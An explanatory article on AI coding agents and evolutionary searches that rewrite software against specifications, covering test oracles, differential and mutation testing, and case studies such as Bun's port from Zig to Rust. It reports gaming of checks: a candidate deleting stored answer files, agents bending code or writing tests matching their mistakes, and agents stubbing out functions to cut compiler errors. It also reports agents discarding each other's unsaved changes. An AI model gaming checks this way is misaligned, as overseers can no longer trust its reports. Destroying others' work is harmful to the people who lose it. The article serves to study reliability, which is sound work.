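# AI agents that rewrite software to match a specification: methods, reliability and safety

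## What it means to rewrite software against a specification

Rewriting software against a specification means replacing a program's code while keeping its required behavior the same. Programmers have always done some of this by hand, usually because the old code was slow, crashed too often, or used a language that few people still knew. AI systems can now do much of the work. Some are coding agents, which are language models that repeatedly read files, edit them and run commands until the new code passes its tests. Others run an evolutionary search, in which a language model generates many variants of a piece of code and a scoring program selects which ones to keep.

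### Interface, implementation, specification

When a spreadsheet user selects a column and presses the sort button, the rows appear in order. The button, the selection and the ordered rows are part of the *interface*, which consists of the commands, functions, inputs and outputs through which people and other programs use the code. The *implementation* is the code that does the ordering. It could be insertion sort, which takes the rows one at a time and slides each into place among those already in order, or merge sort, which splits the column in half, sorts each half and merges the results. On a shuffled column of a million rows, insertion sort needs roughly 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million, but the only difference the user notices is how long the sort takes.

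A *specification* is a statement of the required behaviour. *Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), lists the forms it can take: logical formulas, input-output examples, step-by-step traces, ordinary language, unfinished programs and other programs. An existing program whose behaviour serves as the specification is a *reference implementation*. Anyone replacing old code can use that code as the reference implementation.

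Rewriting software against a specification S means finding a program P that satisfies S and improves on the old program in some respect, such as speed, safety or ease of maintenance. Let R(x, y) be true when y is an acceptable output for the input x. Then P satisfies S if R(x, P(x)) holds for every permitted x. The amount of improvement can vary, but P must satisfy S completely, so a sorting program that loses a row fails however fast it is.

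In an example from the survey by Gulwani and colleagues, whether a rewrite is correct depends on the exact wording of S. The obvious way to average two whole numbers, `(x + y) / 2`, fails when the sum is too large for the machine to hold. The expression `(x | y) − ((x ⊕ y) >> 1)` avoids this by combining the numbers bit by bit without forming the full sum. But it rounds up, where whole-number division of positive numbers rounds down, so for 1 and 2 it gives 2 instead of 1. That is acceptable if S requires only "the average, to the nearest whole number, ties either way", but it is a bug if S is the old program's behaviour on small numbers.

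### What tests can check

There are 2³²⁰ different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, about 10⁹⁶, so nobody can test a program on all of them. Each test checks the output for one input, so a suite of n tests checks the program against the specification on n inputs and leaves the others unchecked.

Suppose a sorting function has to pass three tests:

| Input | Required output |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
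| 5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 9, 7, 8, 7 | 7, 7, 8, 9 |

A program that really sorts its input passes the tests. A program that contains this table, looks up its input in the left-hand column and prints the entry on the right gets identical test results, but given 2, 1 it finds no match and might return the list unsorted.

One defence is to judge the result with *hidden tests*, which the agent (or the human programmer) never sees. A single new list will expose the lookup table. But hidden tests still check only particular inputs, so a sort that breaks on lists longer than 65,535 items will pass them all unless one of them uses a list that long.

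Another defence is to check a property of the output instead of comparing it with stored answers. A tester could generate thousands of random lists and check only that each output is in ascending order. However, a program can pass this check by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, on a sorting program with a bug. Their tests measured whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg altered the program so that it always returned an empty list, which the tests scored as correct.

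Fixing the sorting property takes some care. If the output only has to be ascending and as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it has to be ascending and contain every value from the input and no others, a program can drop duplicates. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) gives the usual full specification as an example. It requires the output to be ordered and to be a permutation of the input, which means it has the same items, each the same number of times. This determines the correct output for plain numbers, but not the order of spreadsheet rows that tie. Someone who sorts a table by first name and then by surname expects the Smiths to stay in order of first name. Merge sort, in its usual form, preserves that order and some other fast methods do not, so a replacement could meet the full specification and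 still annoy many users.

A *test oracle* determines whether an output is correct. The table above and the check for ascending order are both oracles. In a rewrite, the old program can also serve as one. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite six open-source Python projects. Each test case ran the original and the rewrite on the same input and compared their outputs within a fixed margin. This saves the tester from working out the right answers, but the tests may still leave much of the program unchecked. With five or six cases per project, they executed between 20% and 58% of the lines in the originals, so a pass gives almost no evidence about the behaviour the remaining lines produce.

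Gulwani and colleagues note that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same on all inputs. A proof may still be possible for particular programs, but it usually takes considerable effort.

The oracle also needs protecting from the code under test. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. With no answers to compare against, the scoring program gave every candidate perfect marks. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called reward hacking.

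### One turn of a coding agent

A *coding agent* is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read and edit files and run commands, then acting on the results. The model itself only produces text from text. Ordinary software around it, called the *agent harness*, supplies the tools, memory, standing instructions and limits on what the agent may access or change. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

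Say a user asks such an agent to replace the spreadsheet's insertion sort with a merge sort and leave the results unchanged. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a description of each tool, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the sorting file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it back. The next reply might contain an edit to the file, and the one after that a command to run the tests. If the log shows that 9, 7, 8, 7 came back as 7, 8, 9, the harness adds the log to the prompt, and the model's next edit can fix the merging step that dropped a 7. The turn ends when a reply contains no tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls. The real product is the changed file on disk,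 and the final message to the user may be a single line.

Two features of this loop matter for large rewrites. First, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when the prompt passes a set length. On a long job, the agent therefore works partly from a summary of its own earlier steps. Second, the turn ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the code is correct. Unless something outside the model checks the code, the user has only the model's claim that it is correct.

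### One turn of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, each with a score. Course notes from the University of Virginia divide each round into six steps. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other good programs for inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. A language model writes an edit, which the system applies to the parent to produce a child program. The *evaluator*, a program that scores candidate code, runs the child. The system then adds the child and its score to the database, where the child may later become a parent. For the sorting function, an evaluator might test the child on a thousand random lists, give zero if any result differs from the old sort's, and otherwise score by speed. One child might stop splitting the column once the pieces are short and finish them with insertion sort, which is quick on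 short lists. If that saves time, later edits build on it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) built around its Gemini models, works this way.

The search can favour programs that exploit gaps in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator checked only for ascending order. A program that returned an empty list would pass and take almost no time, so it would be the fastest in the population and the system would generate new candidates from it. The user typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes in describing AlphaEvolve, and any candidate over thousands of turns could exploit a gap the user leaves in it.

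The two methods have begun to merge. In AlphaEvolve, the model writes each edit in a single pass and cannot test it first. In AVO, a system NVIDIA published in March 2026, a coding agent performs the variation step and can compile, measure and repair a candidate before submitting it.

### From program synthesis to language models

People have wanted machines to write programs for about as long as computers have existed. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, quotes Alan Turing arguing in 1945 that the machine could do the mechanical parts of programming, and notes that the makers of the first FORTRAN compiler advertised it as an automatic coding system. A compiler translates by fixed rules, whereas program synthesis, the field that took up the broader goal, searches for a program that meets stated requirements.

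Program synthesis was deductive in its early form. Alonzo Church posed a version of the problem in the 1950s, and *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) dates the first deductive systems to 1969–1971. The user wrote the specification as a theorem, "for every input x there is an output y such that R(x, y)", and a theorem prover looked for a proof that constructed y. The system then turned the proof into a program, in which an induction became a recursive call and a division into cases became an if-statement. The code was correct by construction, but a complete formal specification was often as hard to write as the program, and the search for a proof might never finish.

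Researchers turned to examples, which anyone can write but which specify very little. Gulwani and colleagues illustrate this with FlashFill, the feature that has filled in spreadsheet columns from examples since Excel 2013. Millions of the programs FlashFill can express turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and most of them do something the user does not want with the next name. Genetic programming, the ancestor of today's evolutionary searches, generated programs by random mutation. In Solar-Lezama's system Sketch, the programmer wrote an outline with holes for the machine to fill, and could specify what the result should do with a reference implementation. Sketch ran a loop in which a solver proposed a program that fitted the examples so far, a verifier looked for an input on which the program broke the specification, and that input was added to the examples for the next attempt. A coding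 agent's cycle of editing and testing is similar, but its verifier is weaker because a fixed test suite can only detect failures that somebody wrote a test for.

These methods handled only small programs. Gulwani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the best system for finding shorter equivalents of machine code could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, while finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine for computing file fingerprints, would mean exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³. Language models avoided this enumeration by learning from existing code what programs tend to look like. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) tested them on short Python functions specified only by a sentence or two of English and perhaps two or three examples. But language models lost the earlier methods' guarantee of correctness. A model produces a likely program, and its correctness has to be established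 separately.

### Why this bears on safety

Five years later, Sumner (2026) describes a much larger rewrite in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner directed a team of agents that moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days, adding over a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need more than 5,000 hours to read them. Sumner read some of the code and had other copies of the model look for faults in it, but relied mainly on the existing test suite, which passed in full on every platform before the merge. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now failed, all of which the team has fixed. That is a good record for a change of this size, and the regressions give some idea of what a large, passing test suite can miss.

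Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent that rewrote Bun, itself runs on Bun, and its releases since June 2026 use the new version. The rewrite was therefore a case of *self-modification*, in which an AI system changes software that it runs on. That software can include its agent harness or its training code. People directed the work and decided when to release it.

A rewrite of a harness must preserve some behaviour that users rarely see. Codex, for example, confines commands run through its built-in shell tool, while third-party tools have to enforce their own limits. If a rewrite dropped such a restriction, ordinary tasks would still run as before, and a test suite that covered only those tasks would pass.

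## Setting down the behaviour that must not change

Before an agent writes any new code, somebody has to decide which behaviour the new program must keep. Apache SkyWalking is an open-source system for monitoring large software installations. Its users write rules in its own small languages, which a scripting engine called Groovy used to run. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how a maintainer used coding agents to replace that engine, changing about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The agents could redesign everything inside the compilers, but the rule syntax, the configuration keys and the name and tags of every metric had to stay identical to the byte, because hundreds of installations had dashboards and alerts that relied on them. The maintainer had to decide what to preserve because that depended on who was using the program and how, and the code contains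 little of that information.

### Four forms of specification

The next job is to write the required behaviour down. For the spreadsheet sort, it could take any of four forms:

| Form | For the spreadsheet sort | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Sort the rows by the selected column" | Blank cells, capital letters, ties and anything else the writer did not think of |
| Tests | Twenty small tables, each with its sorted version | Every table that is not among the twenty |
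| Reference implementation | The old sort, ready to run | Which of its quirks users rely on and which are bugs |
| Formal contract | "The output is ordered and is a permutation of the input" | Anything the formula omits, such as ties, speed and error messages |

Tests are exact where they apply, but an agent may treat them as the full specification. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that extracts an existing web application's interface, writes tests for it and gives both to an agent that has never seen the original code. On an online shop, the agent passed all 20 tests it could see and failed all 12 hidden ones. The hidden tests failed because they called parts of the shop that the agent had not built, not because of errors in its logic. Its instructions were to build only what a failing test required.

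A reference implementation has no such gaps, since anyone with a question can run it and see what it does. *Building to the Test* (2026) calls using a program as the specification "code-as-spec". In its experiment, agents received a working data table written for one web framework, React, and had to reproduce its behaviour in another, Angular. Whatever the original did was correct by definition. This is convenient for an experiment but awkward in real life, because the old program's bugs become part of the specification too.

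A proof can show that a program meets a formal contract on every permitted input, but somebody still has to check that the contract specifies the right behaviour.

### Running the old program against the new one

Moumoula and colleagues used *differential testing*, which means running the old program and its replacement on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital and recommends it for replacing old software with a new implementation. Its main advantage is that tests take little effort to produce, because a computer can generate millions of inputs.

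Random characters fed to a compiler mostly produce error messages and never reach the code that matters, so McKeeman's team built generators at seven levels, from random text up to valid programs modelled on real ones. They also varied settings such as command-line options, which testers tend to forget are inputs. The first test with random options showed that one compiler could no longer compile its own header files. Some differences are false alarms, because the C standard leaves certain results up to each compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. The tester has to filter these out, then shorten each remaining failing input until somebody can see what caused the failure.

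SkyWalking's maintainer used real inputs instead of random ones. A test framework ran every production expression, more than 1,290 in all, through the old and new engines and required identical results. The comparison was also a useful check on the agents. Apache SkyWalking reports that the main coding agent sometimes bent the code in unreasonable ways to pass a test. It also sometimes misunderstood the required behaviour and wrote tests whose expected values matched its mistake. A second AI system caught some of these tests in review. An agent cannot make that mistake when the expected values come from running the old engine. The post gives no count of the bugs users found afterwards, so it is hard to judge how much the comparison missed.

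In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how much differential testing adds to an ordinary test suite. They asked six language models to speed up or simplify short Python programs, which gave 3,538 usable rewrites. They then ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original on at least one input. Of the 933 rewrites that did, 202 (about 22%) had passed all the existing tests.

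The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o, which are now old, so current agents would probably break fewer programs. The 22% is more a measure of the tests than of the models, and having more tests did not help. A collection with 3 tests per problem missed about the same share of faulty rewrites as one with 21.

### When the reference is wrong

Parts of the WFDB package, which reads and writes heart recordings and other physiological signals, date from 1983. In *WFDB-x*, Sameni (2026) directed Claude Code in rewriting the package from C into Python, C++, Rust, Julia, R, MATLAB/Octave and Kotlin. The C source code took precedence over its documentation as the reference.

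Checking seven versions required tests that do not depend on the programming language. A unit test calls a function inside the program, so a port to another language means rewriting the test as well, and an error in the new test can hide an error in the new code. Sameni's main suite instead runs the programs from outside. Each of its 1,098 cases runs a command with fixed options and files, then checks that the printed output, error messages, exit status and every file the command writes match those of the C programs byte for byte. All seven versions pass every case. Bun's test suite was also independent of the implementation language, so it could be used to check the Rust version as well as the old one. Sameni did not allow the assistant to change an expected result to make a version pass. If a result looked wrong, the assistant had to report it with evidence.

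Matching every byte means copying details that nobody would choose to specify. In C, for example, a whole number that grows too large wraps around to a negative one, and the package's checksums depend on this. Six of the seven versions therefore contain a layer of code that imitates C's arithmetic and text formatting. The byte-for-byte rule would have been too strict for compressed recordings, because two programs can compress the same signal into different files that both unpack to the original. For these, the suite compares the unpacked samples.

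Late in the project, a program called a *fuzzer* generated random recordings and ran random commands on them in the C version and the seven new versions. When only some of the new versions differed from C, the fault was in the new code. When all seven gave the same result and C gave a different one, the fault was in C, which was reading memory it had never set or had already released. This is a sensible way to sort the differences, but the same AI model wrote all seven versions, using the Python version as a template, so a misunderstanding by the model could appear in all of them and look like a bug in C. The project reduced this risk by reproducing and examining each difference.

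Some of the old behaviour was clearly harmful. If a recording does not state how many samples it contains per second, the C library assumes 250. Its sorting program can also silently lose annotations, the labels that mark heartbeats and other events. For example, if three annotations are written at times 5, 0 and 3, only the first survives. Sameni applied each deliberate correction to a copy of the C code and generated the expected results from that copy. A "legacy mode" in each new version keeps the old behaviour, and a second suite of 877 cases checks it against the untouched original. The specification therefore records every departure from the old behaviour, and users who need the old results can still get them. In 20 cases, the C programs crash or give results that vary by machine. For these, the expected result comes from one of the new versions, so the cases check only that the seven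 new versions agree.

Deciding what counts as a bug is harder when nobody remembers why the code does what it does. Fawcett's tool accepts an ambiguous behaviour as intended only if there is some sign that someone chose it, such as a comment or an answer from a person, even if the code and the running application agree. Otherwise it asks a person. Neither of the two applications in the study contained such comments, so this rule has had little testing on real conflicts.

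### Planting faults to test the tests

The usual measure of a test suite is *coverage*, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests. High coverage is easy to achieve. *An Experience Report On Applying Software Testing Academic Results In Industry* (2019) points out that a test that runs the code without checking the result gives the same coverage as one that checks it.

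*Mutation testing* measures how well the tests detect mistakes. The tester makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on one of these faulty copies, or *mutants*, has "killed" it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

The three tests in the earlier sorting example (3, 1, 2; then 5, 4; then 9, 7, 8, 7) run every line of an ordinary merge sort, so their line coverage is 100%. Here is how they do against five planted faults:

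| Planted fault | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Puts the larger item first | Yes |
| Drops repeated values | Yes, with 9, 7, 8, 7 |
| Treats a list of two as already sorted | Yes, with 5, 4 |
| On a tie, takes the later row first | No |
| Ignores everything after the 65,535th item | No |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Each fault that survives suggests a missing test, here one with tied rows and one with a very long list. However, if the specification covers only plain numbers, the fourth change makes no visible difference, because two equal numbers look the same in either order. The change is then an *equivalent mutant*, which no test can detect, and the fair score is 3 out of 4. Large programs have many equivalent mutants that nobody has identified, so the *Experience Report* puts little weight on the absolute score. According to *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic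 Systems* (2025), there is no agreed pass mark, but testers usually consider a score above 80% good.

Planted faults are useful only if they resemble real ones. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied almost 15 million mutants at Google for *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). Google's review system shows developers the surviving mutants, those that no test caught, in code they have just changed. The researchers took serious bugs that Google had fixed and planted faults in the changes that had introduced them. Their results suggest that mutation testing would have pointed to a missing test that could have prevented the bug. They also found that developers who had seen more mutants wrote more tests.

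### How well agents write the tests

If the old program has no tests, an agent can write some before anyone changes the code. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026) tried this on the user-facing half of a commercial web application, about 19,000 lines long. One model planned the tests and others wrote them. Every test had to pass on the existing code, so the suite recorded what the application did, including its bugs. The 382 tests covered up to 78% of the branches in the most important modules. A model then reorganised the application but could not edit the tests, apart from rare changes such as new variable names.

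Nearly 40% of the unit tests the models wrote raised coverage, as instructed, but were ineffective as checks. The team found these through mutation testing and removed or changed them. The refactoring improved the structure, reducing one layer's share of the code from 96% to 29%. But the results don't include a count of regressions, so the main evidence that behaviour stayed the same is that the models' own tests passed.

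Fawcett used mutation testing in a similar way on the online shop. For 32 of 64 routes (the addresses where other programs send the shop requests), the tool produced tests that caught planted faults. The tests for another 14 were too weak, and those for the remaining 18 could not run without a live database or payment service. Automatic tests can also record the wrong thing. The tool sometimes treated a value that changes over time as fixed and wrote a test that required that exact value. It could not record animations because it captured only text and single screenshots.

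*TestSuiteBench*, by Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of how well agents write tests. It covers 165 open-source command-line programs, each with a large existing test suite. For each program, the researchers had an agent write a detailed prose specification of everything the suite tests, and refined it until few errors came from unclear wording. They also made an average of 74 mutants per program, which are altered versions that each break one stated requirement. Six agents then had to write a full test suite from the specification alone. In a separate task, they had to write the program itself from the same specification.

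| Agent's model | Mutants its tests caught | Its tests that were valid | Existing tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

A test is valid if the original program passes it. The best agents wrote mostly valid tests and mostly correct programs, but their tests missed about half of the planted faults. The first and last columns are not directly comparable, because the mutants were designed to be hard to catch, and most fail only one test in a suite of several hundred. The mutants may also differ from the mistakes that agents really make. Still, an agent that gets 8% of the tested behaviour wrong and writes tests like these could easily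 miss many of its own errors.

The missed faults were often simple. One program's search command accepts several files, and a mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests missed this because they never gave the command more than one file. Another mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command shell, and Opus's test missed the fault because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

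Egashira and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote tests barely raised its mutation score, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agent could see the program's output for any input, but it still had to think of which inputs to try. This is a good reason to generate inputs by machine, as Sameni's fuzzer does, instead of relying on an agent to choose them. The quality of the written description mattered much more. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Sol's tests caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the researchers' specification and 4.0% when it worked from the documentation.

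Agents do better when they test a small change. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The agents' own tests caught 68.1% of them. The benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%, and the tests already in the files that the agents edited caught 45.6%.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

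If a new program passes N independent random tests with no failures, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It follows from the chance of passing every test. If the program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, the chance that N inputs drawn at random from them all pass is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. A program with a failure rate above 3/N would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all N tests.

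For 222 tests, the limit is 3/222, or 1.4%. A function that runs a million times a day could fail almost 14,000 times a day and still be within it. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million tests.

Even this holds only if the tests resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each kind of input must be as likely in the tests as in operation. If 222 tests of a sorting function all use short lists, but 5% of the lists that users sort have more than 65,535 items, a function that fails on every long list will pass all the tests and have a failure rate of 5%, well above the supposed limit. Most test suites don't resemble real use, because programmers choose test cases that are easy to write or that stop an old bug from returning.

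The tests must also be independent of each other and of the code. A tester learns little more from two hundred variations on ten inputs than from the ten inputs alone. If an agent has edited the code until the tests pass, a clean run is guaranteed and so provides no evidence about the failure rate.

That rules out using the formula on SkyWalking's 1,290 expressions, because the agents worked until all of them matched. The comparison shows that those expressions work, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for others. The formula suits Sameni's fuzzer better. In the last round of corrections, the C++, Rust and Python versions each had to match C on at least 2,000 random cases. If the cases were fresh and independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15%. That limit applies to the fuzzer's mixture of recordings, which includes damaged ones, and hospitals may see a different mixture.

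### Working from a written specification alone

Sometimes part of the required behaviour is new, so there is no old program to compare it with. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes such a case in a 717,725-line code editor extension. Closing a panel used to kill the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to survive and the reopened panel to resume the live output, with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the code relied on the panel staying open. The existing unit tests could check that other features still worked, but none covered the new behaviour.

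The agent first turned a plain-language request into a written specification. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections, and the number of files involved grew from 110 to 160. It found nothing to correct in the last of those sessions, so Abenhaïm froze the text. The agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours and then fixed the compilation and unit-test errors. In 17 more sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made another 116 corrections, stopping after two sessions in a row with none. Abenhaïm then ran the program for the first time, and it worked. The existing unit tests passed, and no bugs appeared in about thirty later sessions of use. The job took three days and cost $2,430, and no human reviewed the code.

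The stopping rule gives less assurance than it appears to. The number of problems found did not fall steadily. The fifth check of the code found 2 and the sixth found 7, and three checks that found 4 each were immediately followed by one that found 10. The same agent did all the checking, so any kind of mistake it cannot detect would survive however many checks it ran. Checking the code against the specification also could not reveal a bad choice in the specification itself. For instance, when the panel reopens, its start-up, the replay of old output and the arrival of new output compete, and the request did not specify which should go first, so the agent chose. Abenhaïm answered "I don't" when asked in an online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* how anyone could know that the agent had chosen correctly.

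This case study shows that an agent has, at least once, made a tangled change across 189 files that worked when a person first tried it. It does not show how often the method works, because it covers only one attempt, or whether all 31 checks were needed, because nobody tried the same job with fewer. Even if the thirty sessions were a random sample of normal use, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of faulty sessions at one in ten. Abenhaïm acknowledges most of these problems and has published the session logs, but also owns the company that makes the agent, and the code is closed.

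The SkyWalking post and *Rebuild Dossier* share a weakness, since in each the person who did the work also reports the results. In October 2026, Fawcett withdrew a central claim of *Rebuild Dossier*, that the tool automatically stopped agents from building parts that had no tests. The script meant to do this had crashed every time it ran, and the agent harness had treated the crash as a harmless error and let the edits through.

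## Porting a large program with teams of agents

A *port* is a rewrite in another programming language that keeps a program's behaviour and usually its structure. One agent can port a small program in a single session. A program of half a million lines is far too long for one context window, so many agents have to translate different parts at the same time, and the parts must fit together. The port of Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026 is worth studying because Sumner has published the order of work, the mistakes and the cost.

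### Why Bun changed language

Bun runs JavaScript programs. JavaScript frees memory automatically once a program stops using it, but in Zig the programmer has to specify when to free it. Bun constantly passes data between the two, and mistakes at that boundary caused many of its crashes. In one case, a JavaScript program that reset a compression stream during an unfinished write made Bun keep using memory it had already freed, an error called a *use-after-free*. Freeing the same memory twice is a *double free*, and never freeing it is a *leak*.

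In Zig, programmers write a cleanup instruction at each place that needs one, and they can easily forget one or run one twice. Rust attaches the cleanup to the type of data, so it happens automatically. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after freeing it, except in passages marked `unsafe`. Sumner wanted these checks, but expected a rewrite of Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to take a small team a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, had a pre-release model, Claude Fable 5, that seemed worth trying for a week.

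Sumner chose to port everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old code to the new. The Rust also had to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig, even where a Rust programmer would have designed things differently. This postpones some of the benefits of Rust, but anyone who knows a Zig file can check the Rust version against it.

### The porting guide and the table of lifetimes

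Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code. Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide of about 600 lines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of the guide's rules. Agents could not use Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun has its own. They could rearrange code where the compiler would reject a direct translation, but they had to leave a comment so that nobody comparing the versions would take the change for a mistake.

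The second document was a table of *lifetimes*. A lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a piece of memory is valid. Zig code can store the address of some data without stating which part of the program will free it. Safe Rust code has to make this explicit. Suppose a parser keeps the address of the text it is reading. In Rust, there are at least three ways to write that:

| Rust type | Who frees the text |
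|---|---|
| `Box<Text>` | The parser, which owns it |
| `Rc<Text>` | Whichever of several owners finishes last |
| `&'a Text` | Some other owner, which must outlast the parser |

Any of these might be reasonable, but if the agent translating the parser picks the first and the agent translating the code that calls it picks the third, the two files won't work together.

To settle such questions in advance, agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed lifetimes for the difficult ones. Two more agents challenged each proposal before it went into the table. The table was then reviewed for conflicts with the guide, and Sumner read through the result. Agents working on different files could then make matching choices without consulting each other.

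### Three files, then 1,448

The program had 1,448 Zig files, and the first trial covered three of them. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. Most of the project used the same arrangement. Each agent had its own context window. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

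One fault they caught was in code that closes a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The code passed the pipe to a C library, which closes it a moment later and keeps its address until then. But Rust freed the pipe at the end of the block, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with an address. The fix was a single call that stops Rust from freeing the pipe.

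Sumner gives three examples of this kind but does not say how many faults the reviewers missed, so the reviewers' contribution is hard to judge. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they could share its misunderstandings.

Within two minutes of the start of the full run, the agents were interfering with each other's work because they shared one copy of the code. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside all unsaved changes in the folder, including those made by other agents. Another restored the changes, and then an agent ran a command that permanently discards unsaved changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude change the instructions to let agents use git only to save specific files and to bar them from running slow commands such as the compiler. In the final arrangement, 64 agents worked in four copies of the code,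 with 16 in each.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of Rust a minute. They were not compiling it, and at this stage none of it worked.

### 16,000 errors as a work list

Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Crates cannot depend on each other in a circle, and the Zig code had many circular dependencies. One set of agents decided where to move the code that caused them, and another set moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors.

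The errors made a convenient list of jobs because each came with a location and an explanation, and errors in different files could mostly go to different agents. The workflow ran the compiler's checker at the start of each pass, saved the errors by file and divided them among the agents. For each batch, one agent wrote fixes, two reviewed them and one applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, this took about 12 hours, mostly while the Bun team slept.

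The error count measures only whether code compiles. Some agents, told to get the crates compiling, lowered it by replacing faulty functions with *stubs*, which have the right name and inputs but don't do the work. They also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and says the problem went away within a few hours. Sumner generally preferred changing the instructions that had produced bad code to fixing the code by hand, since a manual fix corrects one instance and the agents might write a hundred more.

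### From the first run to the merge

The first complete build failed to link, meaning the linker could not combine the compiled pieces into one program. Once the build linked, the program crashed on startup. Agents worked from the crash reports for each of Bun's commands until Bun could run a test file, then went through the tests in batches of about 100 files.

Some of Bun's tests strain the computer by using up every available network connection, writing gigabytes to disk or starting about 10,000 processes. Asking the agents to be careful was not enough, so Sumner used the operating system to limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

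The next stage used Bun's continuous integration system, a set of servers that build and test each change on six combinations of operating system and processor. Over two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on all six platforms at once on May 14. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code. Writing the Rust had taken about two of the 11 days, and getting it to work took most of the rest. The first stable release followed on August 20.

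On Debian Linux, the final run made 1,386,826 assertions, or individual checks, in 60,624 tests. A check inside a loop counts each time it runs, so a single check can add thousands to the total. The number of tests is a better but still rough measure of how much of Bun the suite covers.

Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out edits. *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, an article on the Dutch technology site Techzine, reported complaints that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Some such changes would be legitimate. One old test fed Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the file and failed the test. But when the tests serve as the specification, each edit changes what the new program has to do, so somebody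 has to check each one.

### What it cost

The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers:

$165,000 ÷ 535,496 lines of Zig replaced ≈ 31 cents a line

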